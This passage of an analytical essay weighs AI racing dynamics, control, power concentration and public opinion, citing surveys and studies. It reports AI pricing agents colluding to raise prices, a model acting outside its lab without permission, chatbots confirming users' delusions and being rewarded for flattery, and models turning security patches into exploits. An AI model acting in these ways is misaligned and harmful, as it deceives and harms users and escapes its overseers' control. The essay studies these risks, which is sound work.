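These payoffs are the same as for two countries that could both suffer from an escaped AI, and each developer does best by doing what the other does. A's best choice depends on p, the probability that B slows. A expects 3p − 2(1 − p), or 5p − 2, from slowing and 2p − (1 − p), or 3p − 1, from racing. Slowing is better only if p is more than one half, so the outcome depends on whether each developer trusts the other to slow.

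Musk and Altman agreed with Amodei's call for a slowdown in September. This is weak evidence that all three think the second table describes their situation, because a developer that plans to race also benefits from persuading its rivals to slow down.

The model leaves out, among other things, that real developers face each other repeatedly, which helps Davidson's case. If each developer slows until the other races, and then races forever, a developer that races first gets 4 once and 1 in every later round under the payoffs in the first table, instead of 3 each time. Neither developer gains by racing first if the chance of another round is always at least one in three. An intelligence explosion could upset this, because a developer that expected to win outright would not fear punishment in a later round.

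There are also more than two developers. If each rival independently slows with a probability of 0.9, and a single racer is enough to do the damage, the chance that all of them slow drops below half once there are seven rivals. The tables leave out governments, which could change the payoffs with fines or inspections, and the public, which has no move in the game but would suffer many of its consequences.

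### The Flash Crash

In the Flash Crash of May 6, 2010, automated systems produced a result that their owners did not want. The two American market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, published a joint report on it that September.

Investors were already nervous about Greek debt that afternoon. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 stock index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency trading programs bought some of the contracts and then began selling them to one another. In one 14-second stretch they traded more than 27,000 contracts, while their combined holdings rose by only about 200. This increased the trading volume, so the selling program sold faster.

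The futures fell more than 5% in under five minutes. Then an automatic safety mechanism at the Chicago exchange stopped trading in them for five seconds, buyers came back, and the price began to recover. Individual stocks took longer to recover. More than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities went through at prices at least 60% away from their earlier values, some at a penny and some at $100,000. The exchanges later canceled these trades.

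The regulators traced the crash to the interaction between the large selling program and other traders' automated responses in a stressed market. This could happen even if every program followed its owner's instructions. But American prosecutors said that Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, had also helped cause the crash. He pleaded guilty in 2016 to fraud and to placing fake orders, though researchers disagree about how much difference he made.

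A five-second pause was enough because the exchange had built the mechanism beforehand and everyone could see the price falling. Human influence over an economy or a government has no comparable measure, and nobody can pause all the companies and ministries that are handing work to AI.

### The "hot mess"

Barak's "hot mess" is a slower chain of reactions that involves governments as well as companies. In his sketch, a backlash against data centers makes computing power scarce. Companies reserve it for their best-paying customers, which widens the gap between people with powerful AI and people without it. The government withdraws new models from the public, partly because it fears terrorism and partly because it wants the scarce computing power for itself. The best AI is then used only inside the laboratories and for national security.

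Rumors spread about what these hidden systems can do, and one or two incidents in which a model acts outside its laboratory without permission seem to confirm them. China stops releasing open models, and Barak compares the mood to the race for the hydrogen bomb. Nuclear powers might also be tempted to use their weapons before AI-based defenses make them useless. Nearly every step before the final attack is an understandable response to the previous one.

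That is also the point of his comparison with the First World War. Germany's war plan required it to defeat France before Russia could finish mobilizing. Russia could regard its mobilization as a precaution, but it gave German leaders a reason to attack at once. Their position resembled the one in the second table, where a side that expects the other to race does best by racing too.

Historians disagree about how far the First World War was nobody's choice. In the 1960s Fritz Fischer put most of the blame on the ambitions of German leaders, while Christopher Clark's *The Sleepwalkers* (2012) spreads it across Europe. Even on Clark's account, a fairly small number of men made the decisions and could have decided differently, which is why some critics consider "nobody is in control" a convenient myth.

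Barak's guess that a bad outcome would probably be a hot mess is also less informative than it sounds, because he describes the hot mess as a catch-all category and most historical disasters have several causes. The idea is useful mainly as a warning that several moderate problems could together do as much damage as one extreme one.

### What researchers have measured

Nobody has yet measured gradual disempowerment across a whole society. In the experiment closest to the theory, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) let AI agents built on the open model DeepSeek-R1 set prices in a simulated market (*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*). They told each agent to maximize its profit over either a long or a short period, and told none of them to cooperate. Two agents maximizing long-term profit settled on prices 22% above the competitive level.

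Three such agents charged 36% more than the competitive price, four charged 11% more, and five charged 3% more. With two agents, the increase fell to 10% when one of them optimized only for immediate profit, and to 7% when one had less data about its rival's past prices. Pairing a larger model with a smaller one made almost no difference.

These agents served their owners faithfully, and in doing so harmed customers. That supports the claim that obedient AI can do harm without anyone plotting it. But the owners gained, so the result isn't evidence that they would lose control. It also complicates the case against competition, because customers were protected by having more sellers and by differences among those sellers.

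In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) at Emergence AI, the company that built the simulation, studied how agents live together. Each of five simulated towns had ten agents, with the same roles, tools and rules against theft, violence, arson and deception. An agent died if it ran out of energy or if the others voted to remove it. The table gives the results after 15 days.

| Model running the agents | Survivors out of 10 | What happened |
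|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | No crimes; 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98% in favor |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | Crime kept rising throughout |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | Violence and arson; all dead within four days |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | Little crime, but no votes and little coordination |
| A mixture of all four | 3 | Crime rose quickly, then leveled off |

The mixed town is the most relevant, because models there behaved differently than they did among copies of themselves. A developer that tests its model alone may therefore not learn how it will behave in a market full of other companies' agents. The figures come from one representative run per town, although Akkil and colleagues say repeated runs followed the same general pattern. The agents also had no human owners, so the study cannot show whether people lose influence over agents that work for them. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes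 a more realistic setting, in which twenty researchers spent two weeks testing and attacking agents with email accounts and file access. Its eleven case studies include unsafe habits spreading from one agent to another.

For *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI to classify 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude between December 12 and 19, 2025. They found a severe risk that Claude would distort the user's view of reality in 0.076% of them, or about one in 1,300, for example by confirming a delusion about a government plot. They found signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief in 0.048%, and had acted against their own values in 0.018%. These last two figures are probably underestimates, because people who regret taking a chatbot's advice do not always come back to tell it.

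Moderate or severe risks were much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8%. These figures cover individuals, not institutions, and Anthropic produced them by studying its own product with two people who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.

Among a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, the ones with a moderate or severe risk received a higher share of approving ratings than average. Companies often use such ratings to train their models, and a company that trained its model to stop flattering people could lose customers to one that did not.

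## What experts and the public fear most

Nobody appears to have published a poll that asks people whether they most fear control of AI by a few, by a rival state or by no one. Pollsters have asked about these dangers separately or asked people to compare two of them, and the results depend a good deal on how they ask.

### AI researchers

In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at major AI conferences or in major journals. It asked 1,345 of them how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. False information, such as deepfakes, ranked first, with 86% saying it deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern, according to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The figure was 73% for authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations and 71% for AI worsening inequality. A powerful AI with badly set goals,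 another of the scenarios, did not make the top five, so no more than 71% rated it that highly.

These items only roughly match the three fears. An authoritarian ruler could lead a rival state or have taken power at home, and respondents could express concern about as many scenarios as they liked.

In June and July 2024, a team at University College London (UCL) asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) sorts 3,718 written answers into about fifty categories. Malicious use was the most common, at 10.6%. Alignment and control accounted for 4.0%, power concentration for 3.9%, existential risk for 3.4% and human disempowerment for 1.0%. Geopolitics accounted for 0.2%, or roughly seven people.

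O'Donovan and colleagues stress that only 3% of researchers worry most about existential risk, and conclude that researchers see AI as a fairly normal technology. But the figure is low partly because they sorted the answers into such narrow categories. Existential risk, alignment and disempowerment together make up as much as 8.4%. Power concentration rises to as much as 13% if one adds inequality, the profit motive and complaints about technology companies. The true totals may be lower, because some answers fell into more than one category. Misuse of various kinds would still be well ahead, at nearly 25%.

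About 5% of the researchers who considered artificial general intelligence inevitable named existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who did not consider it inevitable.

Neither survey is a perfect sample of the field. The response rate was about 15% for AI Impacts and 7.6% for the UCL team. O'Donovan and colleagues also object that AI Impacts has a particular interest in existential risk and asked researchers to predict things they have no special ability to predict. Their own sample has a different slant, since more than three-quarters of respondents worked in universities or research organizations, while companies were building the most capable models.

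### Specialists in risk, security and foreign policy

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a newer survey, conducted from September to November 2025, of 272 people from 37 countries who study AI's dangers professionally. It was a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions several times and can revise their answers after seeing what the others wrote. They estimated the chance that each of 24 risks would cause a catastrophe by 2030, rating only the risks they said they knew about.

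| Risk | With no additional precautions | With practical, cost-effective precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Power centralization | 18% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 17% | 7% |
| Misaligned AI | about 17% | 9% |

The differences in the middle column are too small to rank the dangers. The 95% confidence interval for power centralization alone runs from 12% to 25%. The last column shows that the experts expected precautions to help less with concentrated power than with competition. One of them explained that the organizations developing AI are often the best placed to capture its benefits.

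When all 272 experts picked the three risks that concerned them most, 23.5% included power centralization, which ranked second to weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%). The study had no category for a rival state getting ahead. Its "competitive dynamics" category covers races between states as well as companies, but the harm it describes is the release of unsafe AI, regardless of who wins.

The experts also gave governments and the developers of general-purpose AI the most responsibility for dealing with the risks, and much less to the members of the public who were most exposed. Two-thirds of the UCL team's respondents likewise agreed that the people who create AI systems should answer for their effects.

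National security professionals worry more about foreign adversaries. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) reports that 72% of them ranked adversaries' misuse of AI, such as to make biological or cyber weapons, among the top three threats to the United States. A third expected AI to permanently escape human control within ten years, and 61% put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level at which they would stop pushing for American leadership.

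The survey had only 111 respondents, according to Mauro's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*. It had support from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI. "Adversaries" can also include terrorists, so the 72% does not measure fear of Chinese dominance alone. The survey closed before this summer's incidents with OpenAI's agents, and its lead author thinks those incidents would have changed the results.

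The Council on Foreign Relations asked 350 foreign policy experts what they expected by 2035, rather than what they feared. Brandt and Segal report in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways* that 46% expected the ability to build frontier AI to stay with a few actors, while 54% expected it to spread to dozens of states and other groups. Three-quarters thought that companies and other nonstate actors would gain leverage over governments. Only 5% expected domestic regulators and courts to keep up, and Brandt and Segal describe the experts as nearly unanimous that no one is steering.

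### Americans and the race with China

Pollsters have asked Americans about China more directly than about the other two dangers. In RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), 2,000 people rated from 0 to 10 how concerned they would be if China became the world leader in AI. Of these, 38% answered 10 and 72% answered 6 or higher. They gave almost the same ratings for the importance of American leadership.

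RAND took this as resounding agreement that the United States must win, but neither question included the risks or sacrifices that winning might involve. RAND also found that people who knew more about AI cared more about American leadership but were no more worried about Chinese leadership, which suggests that the worry has more to do with China than with AI.

The newest figures come from Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), which surveyed 3,488 adults from June 22 to 28. American leadership in AI was extremely or very important to 43% of them, and not too important or not at all important to 22%. The share who called it extremely or very important was 26% among adults under 30 and 56% among those 65 and over. It was 54% among Republicans and 34% among Democrats.

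The difference between RAND's 72% and Pew's 43% a year later does not show that support fell, because the two figures count different answers. RAND's includes everyone above the middle of the scale, while Pew's leaves out the 34% who said "somewhat important." Including them brings Pew's figure to 77%.

The way a survey words and groups its answers can make a divided public look worried. Verasight's *A majority worry about other nations winning the AI race* (2025) reports that six in ten Americans are at least somewhat concerned. But only about a third were very or extremely concerned, and 30% were not concerned at all. The question offered no answer between "somewhat" and "not at all," so anyone with a slight worry was counted in the majority.

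In some polls, people must choose between safety and the lead over China. Change Research surveyed 2,702 registered voters on April 3–7, 2026, and a majority preferred stricter AI rules even if that might mean giving up the lead (Swartz, 2026, *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*). Even with that tradeoff, more Republicans wanted regulation than opposed it. A year earlier, the company had found majority support for keeping America's lead and slowing China down. Most voters apparently want both the lead and stricter rules, but prefer the rules if they can't have both.

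The polling company Public First offered Americans a similar choice and got the opposite result: 43% preferred staying at the technological frontier, and 35% preferred responsible development even if countries like China took the lead. The wording may explain part of the difference, since "responsible development" is vaguer than "stricter rules", which suggests somebody restraining the companies. But the polls also differ in timing and respondents, so comparing them cannot show how much the wording mattered.

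Survey sponsors sometimes have a stake in the result. In March 2026, Semafor reported a survey in which AI safeguards and copyright protection were more popular than leading China in technology. The Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative organizations whose members AI could put out of work, paid for the survey (Jones, 2026, *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*).

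An older poll by America's New Majority Project comes closer to comparing two of the dangers directly. It asked whether Chinese Communist Party leadership in AI or rapid AI development in the United States was the greater risk to safety. Party leadership was the greater risk for 43% of the voters the project calls the "New Majority" and 42% of those it calls the "Left Minority," but for only 23% of Generation Z. Judging by these labels, the project seems to favor the first group.

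### Americans on companies and machines

Voters' suspicion of technology companies has grown quickly. Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* reports that in June 2026, 52% of 1,002 registered voters considered Big Tech the greater threat to the country's future, and 47% chose big government. In 2019, 58% chose big government and 35% chose Big Tech. The margin of error is three points for each share and about six for the gap between them, so Big Tech's five-point lead is within it. The 28-point swing since 2019 is far too large to be chance. However, the question was about technology companies in general, and people may dislike them for reasons that have little to do with AI.

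CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026) reported on a May poll of 2,064 adults, in which large majorities thought AI companies were promoting AI partly to gain more power. Two-thirds doubted that government policy would make sure AI was used appropriately. People who distrust both the companies and the government don't clearly belong on either side of Fox's question.

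There is less evidence that the public fears machines taking over. In the Fox poll, 79% said they controlled technology and 20% said it controlled them, though many were probably thinking of their phones. When YouGov asked 20,810 adults in 2023 about AI ending the human race, 19% were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned. At least four other possible causes of extinction worried more people.

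The closest to a side-by-side comparison is a small study by the website Clearer Thinking. Travis M. reports in *Study Report* that 403 Americans recruited online in October 2025 rated their concern about 16 issues. Authoritarian control ranked third, after misinformation and scams. Concentration of power ranked fifth, giving up more and more control to AI seventh, and superintelligence thirteenth. The list did not include control by a rival state. Authoritarian control was clearly ahead of nearly everything below it, but many of the lower-ranked issues scored too close together to rank reliably.

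The study also tested whether more alarming detail would change the answers. Half the participants read only a one-sentence definition of each issue, while the others also read a longer description with examples. The longer version raised average concern by just 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 4, a difference that could have been due to chance.

People who worried about one issue also tended to worry about the others, with an average correlation of 0.48. The public seems to divide more over whether to worry about AI than over which danger to fear, although writers on AI often argue as though one must choose a danger. Many people may not have settled views on the details. Rethink Priorities, which polled Americans on AI in 2023, warned that questions about unfamiliar subjects can produce "pseudo-opinions," answers that people make up on the spot.

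### Other countries

Fear of losing control to machines is more prominent in a Public First poll of at least fifteen countries, including Brazil, India, Japan and Nigeria. GZERO Media (2026) lists job losses, loss of human control and misuse among the most common fears, and says many respondents described AI "taking control" as a major source of anxiety.

The British public is more pessimistic about AI than the researchers surveyed by O'Donovan and colleagues at UCL. In a 2023 survey by Britain's statistics office, which the UCL team used for comparison, 28% of the public thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits. Only 9% of the researchers did.

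People in China and India are often more positive about AI than people elsewhere, according to GovAI's *What does the public think about AI*. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83% of Chinese respondents said AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. This is only weak evidence of which of the three dangers Chinese people fear. Online samples in China lean toward educated city dwellers, and people may hesitate to tell a pollster that they fear their own government's use of AI.

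### Why the share of worried people is not a probability

The share of people who are worried about AI doesn't measure how likely they think a catastrophe is. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* acknowledges that a respondent may call a scenario concerning because it is likely, because it would be disastrous, or both. If 100 people all thought there was a 5% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe, and all were extremely concerned, a poll would find that 100% were worried, though nobody thought the catastrophe was likely. If instead ten of them were 90% sure of it and the other ninety thought it impossible, only 10% would be worried, but the average estimate would be higher, at 9%.

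Asking for probabilities avoids that confusion, but the answers still depend on how the question is worded. AI Impacts asked some researchers how likely it was that advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, and their median answer was 5%. It asked others how likely it was that humans' *inability to control* AI would cause this, and the median was 10%. The second outcome is included in the first, so it cannot be more likely. In a separate study of college graduates, estimates of the risk of extinction from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how researchers asked. The estimates were much lower when people first saw the odds of other rare events.

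The estimates also depend on how a catastrophe is defined. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, it could mean more than a million deaths, the global collapse of democracy, or just $100 billion in financial losses. Forecasting tournaments that set the threshold at 800 million deaths produced probabilities between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030. Experts who specialize in a danger may also overestimate it, and people who fear AI are probably more willing to answer a long survey about its risks.

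A specific forecast is more useful because events can prove it wrong. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that experts saw a roughly 25% chance that two of eight large democracies would become authoritarian by 2040 if AI progress was rapid. This estimate is still a judgment, but anyone will be able to check the outcome in 2040.

Widely held beliefs can also be wrong. In June, 36% of Americans told Pew Research Center that China was ahead in AI and 12% said the United States was, although the best American models were ahead of China's.

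## Whether AI would give its holder decisive power

Who is ahead in AI matters only if the leader can use the lead. People who fear a dominant company or state expect a large, lasting lead that its holder can turn into control over others. In 2014, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage as enough technological and other superiority to achieve "complete world domination," and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum adopt his definition. They point out that countries compete over economic growth all the time, but nobody runs a GDP race, because it would have no finish line. A decisive advantage would give an AI race a finish line. Without such an advantage, a country that reached advanced AI second could eventually catch up, and losing would be much less frightening.

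The fear that competition will leave nobody in charge does not depend on anyone having a large lead, because competitive pressure is probably greatest when companies and governments are about equally strong.

### How a few months could become a large gap

The argument for a decisive advantage starts with an AI company whose models can replace its researchers. The company can run as many copies as its chips allow, and some will work on reducing the computing power each copy needs. If they halve it, the company can run twice as many copies on the same chips, and the added copies can look for further reductions, a feedback loop that is the core of the intelligence explosion.

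Whether progress speeds up depends on how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Suppose the first doubling in efficiency takes six months and the second needs 1.5 times as much research. With twice as many researchers, the second takes four and a half months. If each later doubling also took three-quarters as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings would fit into two years, so some physical limit would have to stop them before then. But if the second doubling needed three times as much research, it would take nine months, and progress would slow down.

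Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth. Rendall and colleagues cite the 2023 AI Impacts survey, in which more than half of the participants saw at least an even chance that technology would advance over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks.

Faster progress makes a lead more valuable even if the lead stays the same length. If capability doubles every *d* months, a developer that is *t* months ahead is 2^(*t*/*d*) times as capable as its follower. With a three-month lead and capability doubling every six months, the leader is about 1.4 times as capable, a gap a rival can probably tolerate. If capability doubles every month, the same lead makes the leader eight times as capable.

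Today's leads are like the slow case. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses METR's data to estimate that open-weight models are 4.4 months behind closed ones in the length of task they can finish. Mozilla also estimates that this length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models, so their lead lets them handle tasks about 1.7 times as long, or 12 hours instead of 7.

The arithmetic treats capability as a single quantity, but a model that is eight times as capable does not give its owner eight times as many tanks. The follower also remains only three months behind, so it would catch up in that time if the leader ran short of chips or ideas and its progress levelled off. The leader would therefore have to use its advantage quickly, by turning better technology into military strength or by sabotaging its rivals' work.

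### How large the leads are now

Raschka measures how far open-weight models trail proprietary ones. He takes an open-weight model's score on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, a common scale for comparing models over time, and counts the days since a publicly available proprietary model first matched it. On December 3, 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Kimi's gap had been only 64 days when its weights came out on November 4. The gap grows by a day each day until somebody releases a better open model, so a single figure can be misleading.

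Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the average gap between the best open-weight models and the best closed ones at about three months in October 2025 and about four in May 2026. Since the best open-weight models are Chinese, these figures are also a rough measure of America's lead over China.

The gap in hacking is longer. GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was the best open-weight model at hacking in October. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry puts it six to seven months behind the best closed models. Britain's AI Security Institute had found a gap of four to seven months for two slightly older models in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The two estimates come from different tests, so they do not show that the gap has widened again.

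Commentary on China's position in the AI race has swung more than the measurements have. In May, Amodei said that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous hacking abilities, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). In July the Chinese company Moonshot introduced Kimi K3, and another Axios article was headlined *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). But by Raschka's method, K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out.

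The real lead may be longer than any of these figures, partly because developers can train their models, deliberately or not, on public test questions. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of four to six months on those with public questions, but eight to ten months on those with secret questions.

The other reason is that the public does not see the companies' best models. Companies test models before they sell them, and they keep some for themselves. An internal model that OpenAI never meant to release was behind most of the Hugging Face attack, and Anthropic gave Claude Mythos only to selected partners. If an American company's best internal model is three months ahead of the one it sells, and a Chinese company publishes its best model immediately, then a three-month American lead in public models means a six-month lead in best models. If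 the Chinese company also holds its models back for three months, the real lead is three months.

Public models are therefore less capable than the best models companies have, but comparing them underestimates the leader's lead only if the leader delays releases longer than its rivals do. An intelligence explosion would give the leader a strong reason to delay. A company whose best model could do AI research might earn more by using the model itself than by selling access to it, and outsiders would then have very little idea how far ahead the company was.

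### Who owns the computing power

Computing power is much less evenly spread than the ability to build a good model. Segal's *The AI Balance of Power* estimates that in May 2025 the United States had about 75% of the performance of large chip clusters and China had 15%, close to the Epoch AI estimates mentioned earlier. According to Liang's *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (2026), only three of the world's 60 largest AI data centers are Chinese.

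These shares matter because AI systems that do research run on chips. A Chinese company that obtained the best American model tomorrow could run fewer copies of it than its American competitors, and would presumably improve it more slowly.

A national project would be in a better position. Liang reports that the largest data centers, including some still under construction, have computing power equal to about 12 million Nvidia H100 chips, or 27% of the AI compute in use. That implies a world total of about 44 million. If China has about a tenth of that, it has the equivalent of more than 4 million, while OpenAI had access to about 1.7 million in December 2025. The comparison is rough and uses figures from different dates, but it suggests that China could give a single project more computing power than OpenAI had then if it pooled its chips, which it has not done.

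Among companies, compute is getting more concentrated. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on it in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's compute spending is growing threefold a year, according to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* estimates that the computing power of all AI chips sold has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, so the two companies are probably taking a growing share.

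Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, expects two companies to control most of the world's usable AI compute by 2028, according to *到2028年，全球大部分AI算力只属于两家公司*, a chart from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. He assumes that they will take half of all new capacity by the end of 2027 and that new chips will do three to five times as much work per watt as the previous generation. If he is right, the two companies would be in an unusually strong position, but each would also be the main obstacle to the other's dominance.

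### What could stop a lead from lasting

Followers have many ways to catch up. They can hire a leader's employees, read its papers, or train their own models on its models' answers, which researchers call distillation. Just knowing that something is possible often helps. Spies can steal what the leader keeps secret, and some analysts cited by Rendall and colleagues think espionage would make any lead brief. Aschenbrenner's complaint about poor security at American laboratories supports their view, because a laboratory has to protect its secrets to keep its lead.

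Very fast progress would weaken the objection that rivals could steal the leader's model. Today, a stolen model that is three months old is nearly as good as the leader's newest one, but it would be far behind if capability doubled every month. A company that expected theft could also improve its security, although this might slow its research.

Physical limits would slow the leader too. AI systems that do research need chips for their experiments as well as to run, so doubling the number of systems without adding chips leaves each with less computing power for experiments. New chips require factories that take years to build. Better algorithms might sustain an intelligence explosion for a while without more chips, but building an army of robots would require mines, machine tools and electricity. A leader that invented better weapons would still have to build them while its rivals watched.

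### "AI as Normal Technology"

Even a leader with a superb model has to persuade people and organizations to use it. This is the central point of *AI as Normal Technology*, a widely read essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean minor. They object to treating AI as something like a separate species, and they distinguish inventing a method from the much slower work of building products and changing how people do their jobs.

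American factories gained little from electricity until the 1920s, about four decades after the first central power stations, because owners had to redesign their buildings and jobs around many small motors instead of one large steam engine. If AI spreads in a similar way, a country could have the best AI models for years before its hospitals, ministries and army worked much better than anyone else's.

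The two have since said what would change their minds. In a July 2026 lecture, *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026), Narayanan said the framework is correct "unless and until" there is a break with the past, such as AI that improves itself. He takes that possibility seriously but denies that any laboratory achievement could suddenly put everyone out of work. On November 10, he, Kapoor and Rishi Bommasani announced a research organization that will try to measure how close such self-improvement is.

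In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) doubt that AI would give its holder decisive power, partly because of an experiment in which expert reviewers firmly rejected the research papers that AI agents had written. They think the gap between AI's performance on checkable and open-ended tasks is growing. But stronger models have come out since that experiment, and AI can speed up researchers even if it can't write a publishable paper alone. METR's recent work suggests that AI may already be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic.

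Slow adoption is a good argument against sudden economic dominance. It is less convincing for the laboratories, which can use a new model the day it is ready, and Narayanan himself says the need to adapt has reached AI researchers and software engineers first. It also has little bearing on hacking, because an attacker does not need the victim to adopt anything. A government that believed it was in a race for survival would probably change its habits faster than a hospital, though armies have often bought new weapons and used them badly.

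### Whether a leader could defeat nuclear weapons

The strongest argument that a leader in AI could not conquer its main rivals comes from James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). A country with nuclear weapons can destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army, so even a richer or better-armed opponent cannot invade without putting its own cities at risk. North Korea has 7% of the population of the United States and a minuscule economy, but its nuclear weapons make it very hard to invade, and America's vast superiority has not persuaded the Kim family to give them up.

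Fearon compares conventional war to a wrestling match, in which size and skill matter most. A confrontation between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of catastrophe. The weaker side can win if it cares more about what is at stake, and a government fighting for its existence cares a great deal.

To escape this, the leader would have to destroy all of its rival's weapons in a surprise attack or intercept all that survived. Suppose the rival has 300 weapons and the leader has a 99% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all of them is 0.99^300, or about 5%, and on average three survive. Even at 99.9%, there is about a one-in-four chance that at least one survives. The leader could not be sure of these percentages, because nobody can rehearse such an attack under real conditions.

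In reality the chances would not be independent, which could help the attacker. One break-in to a command network might stop every missile from launching. Fearon would keep such networks physically separate from all others and use printed tables of random codes for launch orders. He adds that a disabled network can recover, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government.

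Missile defense has similar problems. The rival can use decoys and missiles that change course, hide weapons on the seabed, or smuggle small bombs into the leader's country in advance. Russia's worries about American missile defense seem to have contributed to its work on Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can travel long distances by itself.

The weak point in Fearon's case is that these countermeasures take time. He accepts that speed could matter in conventional war, where a defender may need time to adjust. It could also matter for nuclear forces if one side got decades of new weapons research in a year while the other was still debating whether to believe it. But the leading side would also need time to build what it had invented, and its rival could hide a few bombs more easily than the leading side could find them all.

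Nuclear-armed submarines would be less able to deter the takeover through propaganda that Amodei worries about, because there would be no obvious moment to retaliate. Fearon thinks it is fanciful that AI could make huge majorities believe whatever its owner wanted, and expects more distrust and division instead. He also objects to assuming that AI can do anything the laws of physics allow. If it could, racing to build it first would make little sense, because no safeguard would be strong enough for people to trust even their own government with it.

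Fearon's argument applies only to the nine countries that have nuclear weapons. He expects AI to make armies better at taking territory from countries without nuclear weapons, and he mentions a Chinese attack on Taiwan as a case where better targeting could help the attacker. Nuclear weapons are also no use against a coup. Fearon says he has no considered view on AI systems that threaten people on their own initiative.

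A government might also not believe him. In the same volume, Karl Mueller, who studies how to avert attacks on AI projects, stresses that leaders act on what they expect a technology to do. They might therefore still launch a preventive attack even if AI could not disarm anyone.

### What changes if leads stay short

If nobody can hold a decisive advantage, the abilities that seemed to offer one will spread to many people. Fearon expects the worst security problem to be biological and chemical weapons in the hands of individuals and small groups. He writes that if AI let anyone design a deadly and highly infectious germ, more than one of the world's 8 billion people would try.

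Hacking is the nearer example. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) argues that governments can no longer restrict AI's offensive abilities to well-meaning users, because anyone can download models nearly as good as the restricted ones. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were already public, but users had not yet received them.

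Kapoor and colleagues expect capable models to remain widely available. They therefore put less weight on keeping AI out of the wrong hands and more on resilience, meaning a society's ability to withstand attacks and recover from them. Resilience would help against criminals, but it would do less to relieve the pressure that makes it hard for closely matched companies and governments to pause.

A lead too short for conquest can still help with defense. Open-weight models are six to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking, so people with access to the closed models have about half a year to find and fix flaws before everyone else can download something as good. They also have to deliver the fixes to users quickly, since the Firefox attacks needed only the time between a fix's publication and its delivery.

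## Which outcome would be the worst

People who call one outcome "the worst" may be judging how likely it is, how severe it would be, how hard it would be to reverse, or how much anyone can do to prevent it. An outcome can be unlikely and still severe. If leads in AI development stay short, for example, nobody is likely to conquer the world with AI, but a conquest would be just as terrible if it happened.

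### How values change the ranking

Suppose someone puts the chance of rule by a few at 10%, rule by a rival state at 5% and loss of control at 3%. She assumes loss of control would kill everyone and scores it as a loss of 100, and she scores either kind of human rule as a loss of 40. These numbers are made up. The expected loss from each outcome is its probability multiplied by its loss.

| Outcome | Probability | Loss | Expected loss | Expected loss if extinction counts double |
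|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule by a few | 10% | 40 | 4 | 4 |
| Rule by a rival state | 5% | 40 | 2 | 2 |
| Loss of control | 3% | 100 | 3 | 6 |

She ranks rule by a few first. A friend accepts all her probabilities but also gives weight to future generations, who would never exist if humanity died out. He doubles her figure for the harm from loss of control to 200, which moves that danger to first place. No experiment could settle their disagreement, because it is about what people owe to future generations.

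But to rank the outcomes, the friend still needs to know how long a dictatorship backed by AI would last. If rule by a few lasted forever, future generations would have to live under it, so he should raise the loss he assigns to it as well. Doubling that loss to 80 gives an expected loss of 8, which makes rule by a few the largest expected loss again.

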